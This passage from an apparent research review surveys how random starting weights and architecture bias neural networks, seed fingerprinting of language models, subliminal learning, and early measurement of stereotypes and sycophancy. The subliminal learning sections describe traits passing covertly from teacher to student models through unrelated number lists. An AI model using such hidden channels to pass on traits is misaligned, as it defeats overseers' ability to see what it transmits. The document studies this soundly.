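A random network was then about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. At scale 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but the random networks mostly computed complex functions because there are far more of them. "Simplicity bias" can therefore mean either that a network favours each simple function over each complex one, or that it usually computes a simple function. A network can have the first bias without the second.

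They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The scale-8 network did much worse than the other when the target function was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that chose evenly among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function that disagrees with the target on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ training examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. They multiplied this probability by the prior, using a few of the most accurate functions at each level of complexity. The predictions closely matched the complexities that training produced for three target functions and both weight scales. The prior came entirely from untrained networks, so this match is good evidence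 that the prior affects what small networks learn.

### Simplicity depends on the design

The weight scale is one of many choices that affect the prior. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested a network's parts one at a time. They ran small MLPs with random weights on a grid of two-dimensional points, which produces a greyscale picture of each network's function. They counted smooth pictures as simple because these consist mostly of low-frequency waves and compress well.

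| Part of the network | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale |
| GELU and similar activations | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | Rises sharply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation before the activation | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections | Keep complexity very low at any depth |
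| Gates that multiply two signals | Raise complexity, more so with depth and weight scale |
| Width | No effect |

Larger weights scale a ReLU unit's output without changing its shape, but they push a tanh unit into the curved and flat parts of its range.

Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias towards low frequencies by summing sine waves, with every frequency weighted equally. With random weights, it produced images that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless because it had no bias towards a particular level of complexity. They suggest that ReLU, residual connections and normalisation became popular because researchers kept the designs that worked on real data. If so, the simplicity of untrained networks partly reflects decades of human selection and is not a law of neural networks.

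A bias towards simple functions can be a disadvantage. In one task, a network had to add several whole numbers, take the remainder after division by $M$, and report whether it fell in the lower half of the range. Smaller values of $M$ make the answer switch more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data for $M$ = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalised to new inputs only for $M$ = 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the functions' inputs. *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) cites a similar failure in transformers, whose simplicity bias is so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn.

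The preference also affects which rule a network learns when two rules fit the training data equally well. Teney and colleagues placed handwritten digits next to a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks that started with a bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. Those with a moderate bias towards complexity learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell again when that bias was stronger. A developer who wanted a digit reader could therefore end up with a colour detector that scores just as well in training.

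Untrained transformers also favour simple outputs. Teney and colleagues gave untrained GPT-2 networks one random token and generated 100 more from each, always choosing the top-ranked token. The sequences compressed well on average. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, and tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the MLPs. Some of this simplicity may come from the token preference described earlier, because a network that keeps ranking the same token first will repeat it. The result may not carry over to newer language models. They combine gated units, which raise complexity, with residual connections and normalisation, which lower it, and Teney and colleagues didn't test that combination.

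### What random transformers can already compute

A function can be very improbable under the prior and still be easy to reach from random weights. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the middle layers of small transformers at their random values and trained only the embeddings, meaning the input vectors that represent tokens and positions, and the output matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. Training could therefore only find a better way to encode the inputs and read the outputs.

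The four tasks were adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, adding two ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs for two-layer transformers with vectors of 16 or 1,024 numbers.

| Task | Embeddings only, 1,024 | Fully trained, 1,024 | Embeddings only, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
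|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

A fully trained LSTM, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, scored 53 per cent on ten-digit addition. The wide random transformers scored higher, even though their middle layers were never trained.

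Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithms are available in a transformer before training. The trained embeddings confine the computation to a small part of the space of possible vectors, where the random layers happen to perform the task. A wide network has many such parts, which is consistent with the failures at width 16. The random networks also developed some of the same mechanisms as fully trained models. In the retrieval task, for example, each value attended to its marker and the final marker attended to the matching value.

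The embeddings contributed much of the solution, though. For addition with a remainder, they arranged the numbers in a circle, which is a large part of a known solution that adds numbers as angles. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix, accuracy on new examples of this task was 0.4 per cent, so the answer could not simply be read out of the random layers. The random layers are better described as a large stock of general-purpose operations, some of which the right encoding can combine to perform addition.

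Random transformers did much worse than fully trained ones on a task that required memorising arbitrary facts, learning 4.5 per cent of them against 80.5 per cent. Zhong and Andreas also trained both kinds on short children's stories. A random transformer with vectors of 512 numbers reached a loss of 2.64, against 1.35 for full training. It predicted text about as well as a fully trained model with vectors of 32 numbers and a fourteenth as many trainable parameters. Its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. In one, a boy's tower "fell down and landed on his floor", and then the boy fell down too.

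These results concern what a transformer can easily be trained to do, not a behavioural disposition, since the same networks wouldn't add numbers without trained embeddings. They suggest that full training may not have to build every algorithm from scratch, but Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training uses the mechanisms they found.

### Architecture against starting weights

The prior depends on both the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, and researchers disagree about which matters more. A study of networks that memorise a single image found that those with high frequencies at the start also learned high frequencies better, and attributed the difference to the starting point. Teney and colleagues later started an architecture that favours simple functions from weights that computed a complex one, and gradient descent still didn't arrive at a complex solution.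 They concluded instead that the architecture determines both the initial and the final complexity.

Bencomo and colleagues found that carefully chosen starting weights can matter a great deal. Preparing the weights on related tasks, a method called meta-learning, nearly closed the gap between two designs on simple concepts, as described earlier. They prepared 430 models of four designs in total.

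A harder test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each network received five examples of each of 20 characters and then had to identify new examples of them, a task on which guessing would score 5 per cent.

| Starting weights | MLP | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 200 training steps | 28.5% | 73.6% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Prepared on 30 alphabets, one step | 75.3% | 94.9% | 26.0% | 89.6% |
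| Prepared on 12 ancient alphabets, one step | 60.1% | 89.8% | 10.7% | 55.4% |

Starting from random weights, the transformer was 62 points behind the convolutional network, whose design suits images. When the starting weights were chosen using all 30 alphabets, the gap fell to about five points, but when they were chosen using only ancient alphabets, the gap was 34 points. Good starting weights can make up for an unsuitable architecture if the new task resembles the ones used to choose them.

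Prepared weights can be worse than random ones when the new task differs from those used in preparation. In one experiment, Bencomo and colleagues prepared networks to infer a remainder function from noisy examples, using divisors from 1 to 20, then tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. With 20 examples, an LSTM that read the numbers in binary had a mean squared error of 99 from its prepared weights, and 46 after ten training steps from random weights. A similar LSTM that read the numbers as images kept producing curves like those from its preparation, even when the examples clearly indicated a different curve.

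The two results are compatible because Teney and colleagues changed the starting function, whereas Bencomo and colleagues chose weights for how they would respond to training. Experiments with prepared weights show how much starting weights can matter in principle, but they provide little evidence of how much one random seed differs from another, because prepared weights aren't random.

### Does training sample from the prior?

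When a network is large enough for many different settings of its weights to fit the training data perfectly, the learning algorithm has to break the tie somehow, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes. The simplest method would be to draw random weights again and again and keep the first network that fits. Each function $f$ that fits the training data $S$ would then turn up with probability

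$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Bayesians call this the posterior. Real training works differently. It usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random draw and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data. Researchers disagree about whether it ends up with the same functions, in the same proportions, as random drawing would.

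Random drawing works better than one might expect. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all random networks compute the correct function. A network that errs on more than a fraction $t$ of inputs will fit $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-t)^n$, which is less than $e^{-tn}$. Among the networks that fit, the expected share of such bad ones is therefore at most

$$\frac{e^{-tn}}{q}$$

If one network in a million computes the correct function, 200 examples are enough to reduce the share of networks with more than 10 per cent error to about 0.2 per cent. If all $2^{128}$ functions of seven binary inputs were equally likely, the correct function would be so rare that this guarantee would need almost 900 examples, but only 128 different inputs exist.

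In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a much more general version for ReLU networks. If a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can compute the target, then a randomly drawn network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits $n$ examples has an error of at most about $wdWD/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to $W$, although the number of weights grows as $W^2$. This is because the small network can be placed inside the large one with the spare units switched off. The spare units' outgoing weights can then take any value, since they only multiply zeros, so each small solution corresponds to an enormous number of large ones. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could train a network this way, but the proof shows that generalisation doesn't require an optimiser that prefers simple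 solutions.

The main evidence that SGD resembles random sampling comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until they fitted the training data, then compared how often each labelling of a set of test examples appeared with its estimated posterior probability. The two correlated strongly for several network designs and optimisers, on images and film reviews. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main reason networks generalise and that SGD has a secondary effect. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) goes further, calling it "increasingly evident"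 that SGD behaves like uniform sampling from the networks that fit.

That conclusion is too strong. Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Chiang and colleagues (2023) avoided this approximation by drawing random networks until some fitted the data, a method they called "guess and check". These networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce very confident outputs, so the gradients nearly vanish as soon as the network fits the data, and SGD effectively stops.

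Peleg and Hein used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 small networks each with SGD and with guess and check. With large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check 82.8. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Smaller weights didn't help guess and check, because the scale of the weights in each layer doesn't affect which class a ReLU network predicts. Wider networks improved accuracy with SGD but not with guess and check, so that benefit must come from SGD. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

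Guessing would score 50 per cent, so in this experiment random drawing accounted for 33 of the 46 points that SGD gained over chance. SGD added the other 13, cutting the error rate more than fourfold, from 17 per cent to under 4. It therefore makes sense to call the prior the larger influence here, but SGD's effect was also substantial. That effect is compatible with the correlation that Mingard and colleagues found, since a difference of this size could easily go unnoticed in a comparison spanning hundreds of orders of magnitude.

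*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) explains that it can be circular to say networks generalise because good solutions take up most of the weight space. Whether a solution is good depends on examples outside the training data, so the training data and the weights alone aren't enough to judge it. A claim about simplicity avoids this problem, because one can measure the simplicity of a random network's function without knowing the correct answers. But simplicity explains good performance only when the correct answers are simple too.

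These comparisons are hard to extend to language models. A random yes-or-no function fits $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in 65,000 for 16 images. Real networks can do better, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim in the 2025 paper. They expect SGD to help networks learn useful features of the data, and they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

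## How much of the random starting point survives training?

Comparisons between SGD and random sampling show which functions networks learn on average, but they don't follow one particular set of random starting weights through training. Those weights might leave a detectable trace in the finished model, and might also change what the model does.

A trace of the random starting point can survive training without affecting what the model writes. Pythia's table of input vectors has a few spare rows that correspond to no token in the training text, so only weight decay, a routine step that shrinks weights towards zero, alters them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared these rows at step 1 and at the end of training in three Pythia models. The rows had shrunk, but each still pointed in almost exactly its original direction, with a cosine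 similarity above 0.999999997. An investigator could use them to tie a finished model to its random start.

### Matching a trained model to its start

Li and colleagues looked for a trace of the random starting point in the final hidden vector, from which the network computes its logits. They chose this vector because training acts less directly on it than on the predictions. They fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained network and picked the 50 dimensions of this vector with the highest average values. Then they trained the network on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured how well its values in those dimensions correlated with the untrained network's. The correlations were small at every checkpoint, but on average they were higher than for networks trained from another seed.

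An investigator usually has two trained models and no copy of the random weights. Li and colleagues therefore designed SeedPrint, a test that can compare any two models with hidden vectors of the same size:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs and record their final hidden vectors.
2. Average each dimension over all the inputs, list the dimensions with the highest averages in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
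3. For each shared dimension, measure how similarly the two models rank the inputs.
4. Repeat the selection and ranking with two tables of independent random numbers, to see what correlations unrelated models would produce.
5. Conclude that the models share a lineage if the real correlations are higher than the random ones, with a p-value below 0.01.

The ranking comparison uses Kendall's tau. For every pair of inputs, one checks whether both models give the higher value to the same input, and then computes

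$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The random tables matter because unrelated models also share some dimensions by chance. For example, two unrelated lists of 50 dimensions out of 768 have about three in common.

Li and colleagues trained four small LLaMA-style models on about ten billion tokens. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. The table compares each set of starting weights with the model trained from it and with a model trained from a different set.

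| Seed of the starting weights | p-value, model trained from them | p-value, model trained from another seed |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.43 |
| 123 | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.39 |
| 1000 | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.035 |
| 2000 | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.39 |

All four models matched their own random starting point, and none matched another model's. The models shared the same training data, so the data can't explain why each matched only its own starting point. The p-value of 0.035 is not alarming, because four comparisons of unrelated models have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one below 0.05. Still, four mismatched pairs are too few to show how often SeedPrint would wrongly link two unrelated models.

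These p-values measure how confidently one can detect a correlation, and even a very weak correlation can give a very small p-value. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone gives values of tau with a standard deviation of about $2/(3\sqrt{10{,}000}) \approx 0.007$. Averaging over 50 independent dimensions reduces that to about 0.001. An average tau of 0.005 would then be easy to detect, even though the two models would rank only 50.25 per cent of input pairs in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

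Li and colleagues found that a faint pattern in the internal activations of the four models in the table survived training. This is narrower than their conclusion that the extreme token preference persists during training. They tested hidden dimensions, not favourite tokens, and all four models have a LLaMA-style design, which shows almost no token preference at the start.

### After further training

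Li and colleagues next trained the seed-1000 model further, once on synthetic children's stories and once on computer code. SeedPrint linked both resulting models to the original, with p-values below $10^{-60}$. It did not link the original to seed-123 models that had the same further training. Four older fingerprinting methods failed to link the model trained on code to the original.

SeedPrint also linked LLaMA-2-7B to published models that Meta and other developers had made from it. The p-value was about $10^{-41}$ for a finance model trained on 5 million more tokens. It was 0.002, much closer to the cut-off, for Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens.

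This is good evidence that SeedPrint can trace a model's ancestry, but weaker evidence that the random start survives training. Both experiments compared descendants with a trained ancestor, and descendants inherit what their ancestor learned, so a match could come entirely from that learning. Only the four small models link a finished network directly to its random start, and they were trained on ten billion tokens, about a six-hundredth of the number used to pretrain the Olmo 3 models.

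*TokenPrint* (2026) classes the method with fingerprints that require access to a model's parameters, so someone who can only chat with a model can't use it.

### When the starting scale affects accuracy

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das and colleagues tested whether the random starting weights of image classifiers affect what the networks do after training. They multiplied the starting weights by one of 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The main experiment used ten seeds for each combination of scale, optimiser and batch size (the number of images per training step), for a total of 6,250 networks.

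They define "initialisation memory" as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across the scales. For ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, plain SGD with a low learning rate and a batch size of 128 gave a gap of 26.5 points. Test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 at the largest, even though the networks at every scale reached at least 99.5 per cent on the training images. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, gave a gap of 4.3 points under the same conditions.

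| Training method | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

SGD with a low learning rate had about the same gap between the smallest and largest scales after 5,000 passes through the data as after 300. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe reached 94.2 per cent accuracy with no measurable gap.

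A network with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why extra time can be useless. It multiplies its input by $ab$, so the data can determine the product but not how the two weights share it. Let $r$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $ab$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ to $a - \eta r b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta r a$, so the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ becomes

$$(a-\eta r b)^2 - (b-\eta r a)^2 = (1-\eta^2r^2)(a^2-b^2)$$

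When $\eta$ is 0.001, $\eta^2$ is a millionth, so each step barely changes the imbalance. Once the network fits the data, $r$ is zero and the imbalance stops changing. Small batches reduce the imbalance slightly more because their noisy gradients keep $r$ away from zero for longer. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance much faster, at a rate proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, because it multiplies both weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, whatever the value of $r$.

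Das and colleagues use the same reasoning as a rough guide to real networks. They add up $\eta\lambda$ over all training steps and expect the effect of the starting scale to disappear once the total is well above 1. At a batch size of 128, the gap was 17.4 points when the total was about 0.94 and less than one point when it was about 4.7.

They argue that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the untrained network's prior over functions, because the methods that removed the effect of the starting scale were also the ones that generalised well. But their experiment may not test the prior very directly. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in any layer it follows, so a larger scale in those layers doesn't change what the untrained network computes, but it does make each SGD step smaller relative to the weights.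 Much of the 26.5-point gap may therefore reflect how the networks learned rather than what they did before training.

Das and colleagues tested only image networks and name language models as a case still to study, so applying their results to language models is an inference. Developers usually train language models with Adam-family optimisers and weight decay, the conditions that removed most of the effect in those networks. The overall scale of the starting weights therefore probably has little influence on how accurate a well-trained language model becomes.

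The random seed may still have an influence. Das and colleagues averaged over seeds, and two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. They also write that initialisation "should not be expected to leave a persistent fingerprint" under modern training methods, yet Li and colleagues found one in small language models. The two results are compatible because that fingerprint is a faint correlation in hidden activations, which need not affect accuracy.

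### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student (trained an existing model further) on those numbers. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

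Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. The student still has the original weights. If it takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

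$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even when the input is a list of numbers. A student with different weights has a different matrix $J'$, so the overlap can be negative.

In this argument, "initialisation" means the weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two copies of GPT-4.1 share those weights because both start from the same finished model, so transfer between them is not evidence about the random weights that came before pretraining. Cloud and colleagues did use shared random weights in a toy experiment on images of handwritten digits. But when a trait fails to pass between two different language models, the cause could be differences in their random starting weights, training data or design.

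*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that a trait passes from teacher to student through arbitrary quirks that the two models share. Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to both models' weights, and the change in the student's preferences became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The noise should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the trait. Shared quirks could be left over from the random start, but the noise was added after training, so the experiment can't show that the original quirks survive.

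Another explanation doesn't require the random start to survive either. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts largely like adding one fixed direction to its internal activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. How the direction affects the teacher's numbers depends partly on the model. Adding an OLMo model's directions for various traits to its own activations made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits. Models that represent a concept differently would therefore have trouble passing it to each other, whether the difference began with their random weights or their training data.

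### Transfer without a shared start

To distinguish between these possibilities, Tang and colleagues chose pairs of models that shared some parts of their history but not others. They fine-tuned each teacher on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the [chosen animal]" and had it generate 10,000 lists of numbers. They then trained students on those lists, and control students on lists from the same base model without the preference. A run counted as a success only if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control for that pair of models did.

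In the table, the gain is how much higher the animal's probability was than in the matching control, among successful runs. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so their training data could differ only in order.

| Models | What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Random weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
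| Pythia | Data order, not random weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Random weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Training text, not random weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred far more often than chance in every row, so it doesn't require a shared random start. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, which can't share starting weights, and between Pythia and OLMo.

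Starting from the same random weights does seem to help in Pythia. It helped much more than sharing the data order, and the difference remained when Tang and colleagues compared runs with the same fine-tuning settings. In OLMo, pairs that shared only their training text did slightly better than pairs that shared only their random weights, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the results differ between the two model families, it is hard to say how much a shared start matters in general.

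The same-model rows show that most of the transfer advantage between identical models comes from something other than their shared random starting weights. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from its original random weights, on the same data in the same order, but on different hardware, which can introduce tiny arithmetic differences that accumulate during training. Transfer between the original and the retrained copy was only about as strong as between models that shared their random weights but not their data order.

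The timing of transfer supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues took teacher and student from the same checkpoint and found that transfer was weak early in pretraining, even though the teachers had already learned the preference almost perfectly, and rose sharply much later. If quirks left over from the random start carried the trait, one might expect transfer to be strongest early, when the weights are closest to that start. Shared structure that forms during training must therefore matter a great deal.

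Different models can pass on a preference partly because some of the signal is simple. A student doesn't need the teacher's internal quirks to learn that certain numbers are more common. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began its lists with each number. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

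Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and identical models had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities can include the name of the preferred animal. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one. The student may therefore learn the preference mostly from explicit information about the animal, in which case this kind of transfer reveals little about the random starting point.

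All these results concern simple preferences, mostly for animals, and the most detailed tests used very small models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long fine-tuning that made the students worse at predicting text in general.

### A fault in the released models

Tang and colleagues had to train some of their own models because of a mistake in PolyPythias. That collection includes three "weight-seed" models that were meant to differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their random starting weights. Their step 0 files contain different weights, but by step 1 the original model's weights have replaced them, so all three effectively have the same start as the original.

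This may undermine the earlier comparison of training-data influence, which found very similar patterns across starting weights. That comparison used models of the same size. If it relied on these files, the similarity is expected and isn't evidence about the effect of the starting weights.

The three models nevertheless ended up as far from the original in their weights as models trained on the same data in a different order. At first, they differed from the original only in one gradient that the optimiser had kept from the discarded weights, and in small numerical effects of training. A large distance between the weights of two trained models is therefore poor evidence that they started from different random numbers.

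### From a trace to a tendency

In every subliminal learning experiment, the researchers gave the teacher its preference. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights were sometimes more receptive to it, which is a learning disposition, but no model's preference for dogs came from its random weights. To show that random weights can give a model a tendency of its own, researchers would need to train several models from different random weights on the same data in the same order, and compare their behavior.

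*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) offers a suitable measure. For a given text, it takes two models trained from different seeds and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $i$. The result is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Correlations measure this difference less reliably, because two simple models can rank every token in the same order and have almost perfectly correlated scores even when one is far more confident than the other.

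A difference between two models would count as a tendency in conduct only if it formed a pattern, such as one model flattering users more than the other across many kinds of conversation, and recurred when researchers trained again from the same random weights with the data in a new order. Even a large divergence could consist of unrelated differences across thousands of texts, such as one model preferring "big" in a sentence where the other prefers "large".

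SeedPrint can't provide that evidence, because it compares models' responses to random inputs and doesn't measure what they write to people. Li and colleagues trained the seed-1000 model further on children's stories in one case and computer code in another, and both resulting models still matched the original.

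## How can dispositions be measured in a model that can barely write?

SeedPrint works on untrained networks because it uses random inputs, which a model can process without knowing any language. Tests for flattery or prejudice require the model to know some language, and how much depends on the kind of test. The table lists the main kinds, roughly in the order they become usable during training.

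| Test | What researchers record | What the model must already do |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Which tokens or activations the network favours | Nothing |
| Paired sentences | Which of two similar sentences gets the higher probability | Know the words that differ |
| Internal activations | How activations differ between texts with and without a trait | Tell the two kinds of text apart |
| Multiple choice | Which option label gets the highest probability | Connect each label with its option |
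| Free writing | How a judge, usually another model, rates the reply | Write coherently and stay on the task |

A model that lacks the abilities a test requires still gets a score, and that score can be mistaken for a preference. Random inputs avoid this problem, but they can reveal only preferences with no semantic content, such as an untrained GPT-2's tendency to predict one particular token.

### Paired sentences

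A language model gives a probability to any text, so researchers can compare two sentences without asking the model to write anything. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measure stereotypes with pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". One of their scores is the mean difference in length-normalised log-probability:

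$$\text{LPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\ln P(s_i)}{|s_i|}-\frac{\ln P(a_i)}{|a_i|}\right]$$

Here $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences of pair $i$, $|s_i|$ and $|a_i|$ are their lengths, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A positive score means the model favours the stereotyped sentences on average.

Take the Italian pair with invented numbers. Suppose "lazy" is one token and "diligent" is two, so the sentences have 10 and 11 tokens, and suppose their log-probabilities are −42.0 and −49.5. The score for this pair is

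$$\frac{-42.0}{10} - \frac{-49.5}{11} = -4.2 + 4.5 = 0.3$$

so the model favours the stereotype by 0.3 per token. The raw difference of 7.5 would make the "lazy" sentence about 1,800 times as probable, but much of that comes from the extra token in "diligent".

A simpler score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the stereotyped sentence. Yahia and colleagues used it to follow models through training on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 pairs, and measured sentence length in bytes (roughly, letters). A model with no preferences should score about 50 per cent. The untrained OLMo 2 1B scored 46 per cent overall, but only 21 per cent on religion and 27 per cent on sexual orientation. The religion score comes from 111 pairs, and 111 coin tosses would almost never come out so uneven.

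The network had never seen any text, so the likely cause is the scoring. As with the MMLU answers, each token lowers the log-probability by about $\ln V$, so a sentence with $n$ tokens and $b$ bytes scores about

$$-\frac{n}{b}\ln V$$

and the sentence with more letters per token wins. If "Christians" and "Jews" are one token each, the untrained model will usually prefer a sentence about Christians to the same sentence about Jews, whether the sentence is an insult or a compliment.

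The model's score at step 0 is therefore a better baseline than 50 per cent. The religion score rose from 21 per cent at step 0 to 41 per cent by step 5,000, a large move towards stereotypes. Against a baseline of 50 per cent, the later score would look like a bias against stereotypes. The comparison with step 0 is still rough, because the effect of token length probably fades as the model learns the words.

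Another check is to include a meaningless sentence among the options. StereoSet, a second benchmark in the same study, uses sentences like "The chess player was fox". If a checkpoint can't reliably prefer the sensible sentences to the meaningless one, its choice between the sensible ones is weak evidence of a disposition.

Single sentences give unreliable scores. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) compared the probabilities that BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, gave to "he" and "she" as the missing word in sentences such as "___ is a nurse", covering 923 professions. The ratio between the two probabilities kept changing long after the training loss had levelled off, and ratios from BERT models with different seeds correlated at only about 0.6.

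Averaging over many sentences helps, but small sets remain noisy. Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, and the scores on 72 sentence pairs about physical appearance spanned 19 percentage points. The share of heads in ten sets of 72 coin tosses would typically span about 18. Over all 1,677 pairs, the models' scores spanned 3.9 points, compared with about 3.8 for coin tosses. Chance alone could therefore explain both spreads, without any real difference in tendency between the seeds.

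### Internal activations

Researchers can also look for a trait inside the model. They run it on texts that show the trait and on texts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

$$v = m_{+} - m_{-}$$

The result is a direction in the model's activations, such as a persona vector. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It used 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and offers two options, A and B. Each question had two copies, one ending with the letter that agreed with the user and one ending with the other letter.

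The model doesn't have to write anything for this test, but it must connect the final letter with an opinion earlier in the text, so this version is no easier than a multiple-choice question. Using contrasting passages of ordinary prose would require less of the model.

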